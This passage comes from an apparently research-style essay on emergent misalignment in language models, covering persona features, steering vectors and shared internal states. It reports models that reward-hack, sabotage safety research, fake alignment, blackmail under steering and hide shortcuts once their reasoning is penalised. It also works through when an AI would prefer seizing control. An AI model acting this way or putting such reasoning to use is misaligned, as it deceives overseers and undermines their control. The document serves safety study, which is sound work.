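This feature became more active in every broadly misaligned model examined, whatever the subject of the bad training data. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it made such answers less common. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Some models trained to reason aloud described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

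The waist contains more than one feature. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase falsehoods. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and they had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. "Evil" is therefore too simple a name for what these models learned, which seems to be different mixtures of a few kinds of bad character.

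### Directions that different models share

A shared waist should look similar in models that learned different things. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a single direction that made an aligned model misaligned when added and made many different misaligned models more aligned when removed.

Nadaf tested this further in a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model. To find directions for character, Nadaf had the unmodified model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful, and recorded the differences in its internal values. These differences gave four directions, out of a possible 5,120, for each of four subjects: code, medicine, finance and sport. The sets overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions. So the model already represented recklessness in a largely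 shared way across the four subjects before anyone trained it to misbehave.

Three models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports shifted in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. When Nadaf removed the character directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the character directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

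These results pass the mediation test both ways, but removing the character directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray a bad adviser at all, rather than a link between bad advice and general misconduct. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misaligned answers, which suggests that the model had other ways to produce them by then or that the late removal was too weak. Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the security-course result in ordinary answers. It gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

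Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models, and steering with them produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely sources and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the character account over the idea that fine-tuning builds a new drive, because the text the models learned from already contained the material for the misconduct.

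*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests instead that good behaviour in many subjects may depend on shared directions that a model acquires during its training as an assistant, and that narrow fine-tuning weakens them. The waist of the bow tie would then support good behaviour, and bad behaviour would be what remains when the waist weakens. Wang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, the ordinary one and one without safety training that answered harmful requests. Both became broadly misaligned to about the same degree. But the version without safety training had still been trained as a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning could have weakened other shared directions for good behaviour.

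### Whether the broad change is easier to learn

Training on insecure code could have taught GPT-4o to misbehave only when writing code, but misbehaving in general may be easier to learn because the model already has a state for bad characters that is connected to many kinds of behaviour. Raising that state's activation in every context fits all 6,000 training examples. To misbehave only in code, the model would have to raise it for code and keep it low elsewhere, or form new connections that affect only code. Training also tends to strengthen patterns that are already strong, which should favour the broader solution.

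Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments fit this explanation. Rewarding wrong answers also made models broadly misaligned, even though a reward is just one number. Written examples of bad advice contain much more information about the kind of adviser who would write them. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

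Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched more directly for narrow solutions, meaning models that fit the training data equally well but behave better elsewhere. They varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task and found no strong examples. This supports the claim only mildly, since other methods could still find narrow solutions. They also found that they could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, recorded on the test questions alone, to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. How broadly fine-tuning changes behaviour therefore depends partly on connections the model already has.

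Nadaf measured the effect of the first training step. A step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely, slightly more so than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. A step on harmless conversation made them more likely still. The comparison between the two steps on identical code supports a small effect of apparent intent, but most of the early increase has some other cause.

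The accounts also differ on what happens when bad data covers more subjects. If the amount of training is fixed, separate habits should each get less of it, whereas several kinds of bad advice should be stronger evidence of a bad character. Nadaf spread the same amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. The probability the model gave to misaligned answers rose by slightly more than the separate effects could explain. A judge model rated 26.9% of its answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models, but the difference could have been due to chance. With a matching mixture of harmless data, the rate was 1.0%, so variety alone wasn't responsible.

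### Cheating with permission and without it

Cheating on tests is a more realistic lesson than insecure code or absurd advice, because models can discover it during ordinary reinforcement learning. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward through a flaw in how it is calculated. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could lead to much more serious misconduct. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks used in Anthropic's production training.

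*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the finding that, after learning to cheat, the model also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to be better aligned than it was. The page *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. When told that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but didn't develop the broader misconduct.

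Permission is the most informative of these remedies because the model performs the same kind of act for the same reward with or without it. If the reward had strengthened a drive to cheat and that drive caused the sabotage, permission should have made little difference. A model that wanted only reward would also have had the same reason to cheat in both cases. On the character account, however, permission makes cheating weaker evidence of dishonesty. Suppose a model starts with a 5% probability that the assistant is dishonest. If a dishonest assistant would cheat without permission 60% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time, one rewarded cheat raises that probability to 24%. If permission raises those rates to 95% and 90%, the probability rises only to 5.3%.

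Another possible explanation is that the model attached its bad conduct to the permission prompt, in which case that conduct disappears when the prompt does. Nadaf cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment that seemed to be gone returned in contexts that encouraged it, as a habit tied to a particular prompt could. After training a model with permission, researchers therefore need to test it on many prompts, including some that resemble the permission prompt.

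Jose and Stastny reproduced the main pattern in Llama 3.3, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could reliably pass only by cheating, and gave it hints on how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost all the time. They also became more misaligned on other tests, such as one in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague to gain influence. Models trained with permission to cheat scored much like those that never learned to cheat.

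The researchers then tried to permit reward hacking in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model began to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37–0.55 on the researchers' combined scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25–0.36 for the other model.

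Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents added a new association but couldn't break the old one between cheating and bad conduct. In a control experiment, about 19,000 documents linked cheating with judging acts by their consequences, a connection the model hadn't previously made. After learning to cheat, the model more often judged acts that way in its answers. A model's stated opinion of cheating therefore doesn't reliably predict what else it will learn from cheating. This counts against the simplest form of the character account, under which a model that sincerely saw cheating as helpful should have treated it as evidence of a helpful assistant. The links between states inside the network apparently matter more than the opinion the assistant expresses.

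Other attempts have had weaker results. When Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained several open models, the models learned to cheat consistently but became broadly misaligned only in some runs. Giving them permission to cheat didn't help, and one prompt asking for cheating led to the highest average misalignment. One of the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to say much about this. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models that cheated scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they were more likely to deceive users about missing tools and to sabotage oversight. Cheating can spread to other misconduct, but how far depends on the model and its training.

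Steering Claude toward "desperate" also made it cheat more, so a drive-like state and a character could both contribute. The state might start the cheating under pressure, and the character might determine what the model learns from getting away with it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A new situation can also mean working with new teammates. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which was forbidden. Some cheated without any example. Cheating was far more common among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted than among agents working alone.

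Learning one trick doesn't explain why the cheating carried over to new tasks, unless the same trick worked there. An agent whose only goal is to pass the tests might cheat after learning that cheating succeeds. But seeing a teammate's cheat rejected did little to prevent cheating, and in Vaid's experiments many agents kept cheating even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every attempt. An agent focused on passing could still have learned from a rejected cheat that cheating was possible, and tried a better version. The character account explains the results more simply, because it assumes only that the agents took their teammates' conduct as a sign of how agents in this team behave. It also fits the finding that warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, although a warning might work just as well on an agent that just follows instructions.

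Varying the source of the example could help separate these explanations. Researchers could describe the same cheat in a neutral manual, show it in a teammate's work, or attribute it to an outsider the team distrusts. An agent that only needed to learn the method should cheat about equally often in all three cases, while one that copies its team should cheat most after seeing the teammate's work. If the teammate's cheat also made the agent less honest with users about unrelated work, the example would have changed a state broader than the agent's attitude to tests.

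## Whether shared states make a model easier to steer or easier to break

If one internal state drives many behaviours, developers can read and change those behaviours in one place. Suppose developers want a coding agent to be less persistent, and the agent responds to each of 20 kinds of obstacle in five ways. If each obstacle has a separate link to each of its responses, the developers may have to find and weaken 100 links. If all the obstacles act through one "blocked" state, the developers can turn that state down, and the change will also cover any new obstacle that triggers it. But a mistake or an attack that alters the state will also alter all 100 responses.

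### Persona vectors

The best-developed tools of this kind are persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They are activation directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (stating invented facts). *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes the procedure, which has four steps.

1. Prepare 20 questions, five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite.
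2. Combine every instruction with every question and have the model answer each combination ten times, which gives 1,000 answers of each kind.
3. Have a judge model score the answers, and discard those that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
4. Average the model's internal values over the remaining answers of each kind, and subtract one average from the other.

Developers monitor a model by measuring its internal activations along the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares this measurement with a judge's rating and with the model's actual choices, such as how many dollars it shares with another player. The comparison matters because the measurement could track the topic of a conversation instead of the model's conduct. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a related direction, the "Assistant Axis" of Lu and colleagues, which measures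 how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. Movement along this axis can coincide with undesirable behaviour.

To correct an unwanted trait, developers can subtract its vector while the model writes. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, a method called preventative steering. Suppose the model starts with a reading of 2 on the hallucination direction, and matching the training answers requires a reading of 8. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the model's own contribution to 8. If developers add 6 during training, the total is already 8, so fine-tuning leaves the model's contribution at 2. When they stop adding the 6 after training, the reading returns to 2.

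Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two uses by teaching a Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more on other questions. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Adding the vector during training controlled hallucination just as well and left accuracy at 79%.

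Chen and Arditi had predicted the extra hallucination. The model's earlier training supports neither new facts nor invented ones, so the two are alike to the model. Fine-tuning on new facts can therefore teach it those facts or make it more willing to state things its training doesn't support. If that willingness is a shared state, turning it down afterwards should suppress the new facts along with the invented ones, which would explain the fall to 37%.

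Persona vectors also form early in training and persist. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors from an open model, OLMo 3, at 17 points during its training on text. The vectors were useful after only 0.22% of that training, and the early ones still steered the finished assistant. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a vector can steer a model without closely matching the model's own direction. Later training on people's preferences weakened evil and sycophancy but left the directions in place. Developers and attackers can therefore both expect to find the same directions after further training.

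### Side effects on refusal

Chen and Arditi checked that preventative steering preserved the model's general knowledge, but not whether it changed the model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using three models they fine-tuned on answers full of hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and how strongly the models still hallucinated.

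| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | With the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%. Fine-tuning on hallucinations seems to have damaged refusal, since the same Llama model helped with only 8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on sycophantic answers. Much of the steering's effect may therefore have been to prevent that damage.

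A single state could control both behaviours even if they don't fall together, because a score near 100% may not reflect a change in the state. If the state fell from 10 to 6, hallucination could stay near its maximum while most refusals returned, just as a rat might drink as fast as it can at two different levels of thirst. To tell whether one state or two are involved, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with milder training data, so that neither score starts near its limit.

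The side effect was good in this case, but unintended. Steering against sycophancy gave mixed results. On the Llama model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise. The large changes are hard to dismiss, and a test of general knowledge alone would have missed them.

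### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by writing an instruction in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering with prompting on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting the steering until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. Scores are out of 100, and higher scores mean the answers showed the requested trait more strongly.

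| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard persona vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned directions at all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned directions at all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The standard method did badly, and one reason may be that it pushes equally hard on every word. When Heyman and Vandeputte measured what a prompt does to a model's internal values, they found large changes at some words and almost none at others. Their improved method therefore estimates from the model's current state how hard to push. In the notation used for steering earlier, it replaces *h* with

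*h* + *α* max(0, *w·h* + *b*) *v*

where training sets *v*, *w* and *b* to imitate the effect of the prompt. However, learned directions with a fixed strength did about as well once they acted at every layer, so varying the strength can't account for most of the improvement.

Directions of this kind worked less well for formatting instructions. On the largest model tested, prompting produced the requested format 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Combining the two raised the figure to 93.1%, so steering can still add something to a prompt. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the steered values closer to the prompted ones. This suggests that a single direction per layer couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect, and that these instructions may need more than one independent pattern.

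A broader comparison was less favourable to steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma models with 500 concepts, and measured damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt did more damage overall. On the smaller model, prompting raised expression of the concept by 0.96 on a two-point scale and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.11. A lightweight form of fine-tuning raised expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.30. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised expression by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48.

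Most of these concepts came from a list of features found inside the models, and the test was whether the concept showed up in an answer. A method could do well by making a model talk about cooking without changing its goals. The results are therefore better evidence about side effects than about motives.

Older tests found that steering is also unreliable from one model to the next. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three methods, none of them persona vectors, on up to 36 models. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that failures can be predicted from the difference in internal values within each pair of training examples. Steering works better when these differences point the same way across pairs. We should expect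 this if some behaviours depend on a shared direction and others don't.

Where a direction exists, steering along it can have a predictable effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), all three judge models, from different organizations, rated traits as steadily stronger as steering increased, although traits that safety training had discouraged were harder to steer. Large models can partly undo steering. When researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an unrelated subject, it sometimes stopped, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question, which smaller models rarely did.

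Almost all of this work concerns chat. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers mostly set steering strength in single exchanges, although models increasingly work as agents that use tools. A strength that makes one answer slightly more cautious could have a very different effect over 200 steps, because each steered step changes what the agent reads at the next.

### Changing the goal of a search

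In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a more ambitious use of a single control point. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* recommends replacing an AI's goal directly instead of adjusting a trait. Wentworth assumes that the AI has an internal concept of what its developers want, such as "what the user intends", and a general search process that can take any goal and look for plans to achieve it. Developers would find both and connect the concept to the search process.

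The waist in this proposal is the place where the search process holds its current goal. An agent with one overall goal would have such a place, but an agent made of separate habits wouldn't. An agent with several drives might have several competing goals, and replacing one would leave the others. Wentworth accepts that developers would still have to choose the right goal, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He adds that an AI without a general search process might not be very dangerous anyway.

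In the discussion below the essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that trained systems would contain a search of this kind. An AI that can do 10<sup>15</sup> calculations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans, so most of its skill must lie in choosing which few plans to consider. If its way of choosing suits only the old goal, changing the goal will leave it considering the wrong plans. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose shortcuts for judging positions all concern winning. Most of those shortcuts would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

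Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination, and an AI can calculate it by ignoring the walls. People also switch between unrelated tasks in a single job, which suggests that they have a search process that accepts new goals. Shah granted that an AI could be built this way but still expected real systems to be more specialized. The disagreement is partly about how much of an agent's competence is tied to particular drives and how much any drive can use.

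Work on small agents gives some support to both views. When Bush and colleagues edited a Sokoban network's internal values, it carried out a different plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies both a planning process and a learned estimate of value in a Sokoban network, and describes the network as an agent that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. But changing a plan for where to push a box is easier than giving the network a goal other than solving puzzles. *Path Channels* also found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan, so editing everything a probe reads would change those channels too.

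A direct attempt at Wentworth's proposal mostly failed. In 2025, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reported a search for goals inside a small reinforcement learning agent. The researcher found reflexes tied to particular goals, some of which could be redirected, but no general reasoning process to retarget. This may be because the agent had little need to reason. Still, the result suggests that an agent can behave as if it had a goal without having a single place where that goal can be changed.

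### Satisfying a drive instead of removing it

Another proposal is to leave an unwanted drive in place and keep it satisfied. Hunger evolved for reasons unrelated to morality, but it is compatible with being a good person. Most people would steal before they starved, so stable societies try to give everyone an honest way to get food. Similarly, if an AI wants high scores, developers could give it high scores, which costs almost nothing, so that it has less reason to cheat.

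Developers would first offer the AI choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, to find out how much reward is enough to satisfy it. In one hypothetical case, the AI won't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of paying 0. The developers would then give it that reward after every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. If the AI cares about the training update itself, they could compute the update but never apply it to the model in use.

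Suppose the promised reward is worth a fraction *s* of the most the AI could get by seizing control, and the AI thinks the developers will keep their promise with probability *q*. If a failed attempt gets it nothing, the AI should prefer to cooperate as long as its chance of success is below *q* × *s*. With *s* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.9, it would need a chance of success above 89% to prefer seizing control. An AI that expected cooperation to get it only 30% of what it wanted would try to seize control once its chance of success passed 30%.

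This works only if the drive can be satisfied. A habit of exploiting faulty tests would continue however much reward the model had already received, because a faulty test would still trigger it. An agent that wants as much reward as possible would never have enough. Even hunger meets this condition only partly, since a food cue can make a full rat eat. Developers could check whether a model's drive can be satisfied by giving the model its full reward before a task with an exploitable test and seeing whether it cheats less than a model that has yet to earn the reward.

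Satisfying one drive could also give others more influence. If an AI mostly wanted to score well but partly wanted power, a guaranteed score would leave power as its main reason to act. An AI might also hide what it wants or doubt the promise. If doubt lowers *q* to 0.5 in the example, the threshold falls to just under 50%. The AI might put less effort into its work once it no longer needs the reward, and a vastly more capable AI might be confident enough of success to ignore the offer.

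A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls all the food, but less reliably when the trainer can't see it or there is food spilled nearby. Similarly, keeping an AI "hungry" for reward should work best on tasks that developers can check. Satisfying its desire for reward should help most on research they can't check closely, although that is also where they would find it hardest to notice laziness.

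### Damage and capture at the core

Biologists noticed early on that bow-ties are robust in one way and fragile in another. In *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010) describe a bow-tie in how the immune system detects microbes. More than 1,000 microbial molecules reach the body's cells as about 20 kinds of signal, which about ten types of receptor detect. Four adaptor molecules pass the signals on, eventually activating more than 500 genes. The system copes well with new microbes because they usually carry something that an existing receptor recognizes.

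Tieri and colleagues report that removing central adaptor proteins kills mice, because the animals then fail to detect infections properly. They also warn that anything that takes over the core can make the whole system harm itself. Metabolism is also a bow-tie, but it is less fragile. Its core of 12 common molecules has many internal connections and can survive the loss of a single component. A waist is therefore safer if it contains several parts that can do one another's work.

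In some language models, refusal of harmful requests depends so heavily on one activation direction that removing it disables most refusals.

A drug of abuse can capture a person's drives without damaging them. It produces a signal that normally accompanies food, sex or other useful things, and the person then plans and persists to get the drug. An AI's shared state could be exploited in the same way. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude blackmail and cheat more often, and an attacker without access to a model's activations might achieve something similar with text written to raise the state. The attacker wouldn't need to find a weakness in each behaviour separately.

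A shared state is also hard to correct once many behaviours depend on it. If a "blocked" state makes an agent look for ways around an administrator's notice, developers could weaken the link between the state and the search for another route, but this would also make the agent worse at dealing with missing files and crashed servers. Ordinary training on those tasks would then strengthen the link again. It would be better to stop the notice from triggering the state, without changing how the agent responds to other obstacles. In the networks that Itoh and colleagues evolved, a waist persisted long after the task it suited was gone, so we shouldn't assume that further training will remove a bad one.

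### One drive or several

Animals may get some protection from having more than one motivational system. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) treats each drive as a proxy for evolutionary fitness. Eating usually helps an animal survive and reproduce, but an animal that did nothing else would not survive or reproduce for long. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and the striatum, a region that helps select actions, works like a "parliament" that settles conflicts among goals. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that the goals together track fitness better than any one of them pursued to excess. They describe addiction as the system getting stuck on a single goal.

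Suppose each drive has a 2% chance of coming out of training with the wrong object. An agent with one drive has a 2% chance of being wrong about everything. An agent with five independent drives has almost no chance of that, but a 9.6% chance that at least one drive is wrong. Having several drives is safer only if the sound ones can restrain the faulty one. If the faulty drive can act on its own, for instance whenever its cue is the strongest in sight, more drives give the agent more ways to fail.

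It is also doubtful that the five drives are independent, because a single flaw in how developers calculate reward could distort them all in the same direction. Animals have a similar weakness. People, for example, have many motives but still become addicted, perhaps because hunger, thirst and other drives all act through a common system of wanting, which drugs can affect. If so, having separate drives offers little protection against an attack on the system they share.

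Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support their argument with examples from brains, genes and societies, not with an experiment that varies the number of drives. Researchers could run one in simulated agents by giving some agents one need and others five, introducing an object that satisfies a need without benefiting the agent, and counting how many agents starve beside it. For language models, the more practical lesson is probably to avoid relying on one state for both ability and restraint. If the state that makes an agent persistent is separate from the one that makes it ask permission, developers can turn down the first without losing the second, and an attacker has to defeat both.

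### Suppressing one outlet

Developers might try to control a drive by penalizing something it produces. On October 13, 2026, Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop didn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts overall. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

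The result fits a shared state, perhaps a drive to finish the task with little effort, that leads the model both to write about shortcuts and to take them. The penalty reduces the writing, but the state remains and can still lead the model to take shortcuts.

A shared state doesn't make this outcome inevitable, though. Let *a* be the strength of the link from a task to the drive, and let *b* and *c* be the strengths of the links from the drive to writing about shortcuts and to taking them. All three start at 1. If gradient descent reduces writing about shortcuts, *ab*, by 61%, to 0.39, and nothing else affects the links, *a* and *b* both fall to about 0.62. Shortcut-taking, *ac*, then also falls to about 0.62, although nobody penalized it. It stays at its old level only if something sustains it, such as the reward that shortcuts continue to earn.

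Separate mechanisms would explain Google's figures as well as a single overall goal would. If one habit produces shortcuts and another produces comments about them, a penalty on comments will weaken the second habit and leave the first. An agent with one overall goal might work out that mentioning shortcuts lowers its score, and stop mentioning them. The figures also don't show the model switching to a new means to its goal. Writing about a shortcut doesn't achieve what taking it achieves, so the model could still use its original means despite the penalty.

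To test whether a shared state was involved, researchers would have to look for one that rises before both silent and open shortcuts, and track it through a repeat of the training run. If the drive survived the penalty, the state should stay high as the comments disappear, and removing it should reduce both kinds of shortcut. Researchers could also block the shortcuts while leaving the reasoning unpenalized. A model with a drive to finish with little effort should then try another way to save effort, perhaps one that nobody had thought to penalize.
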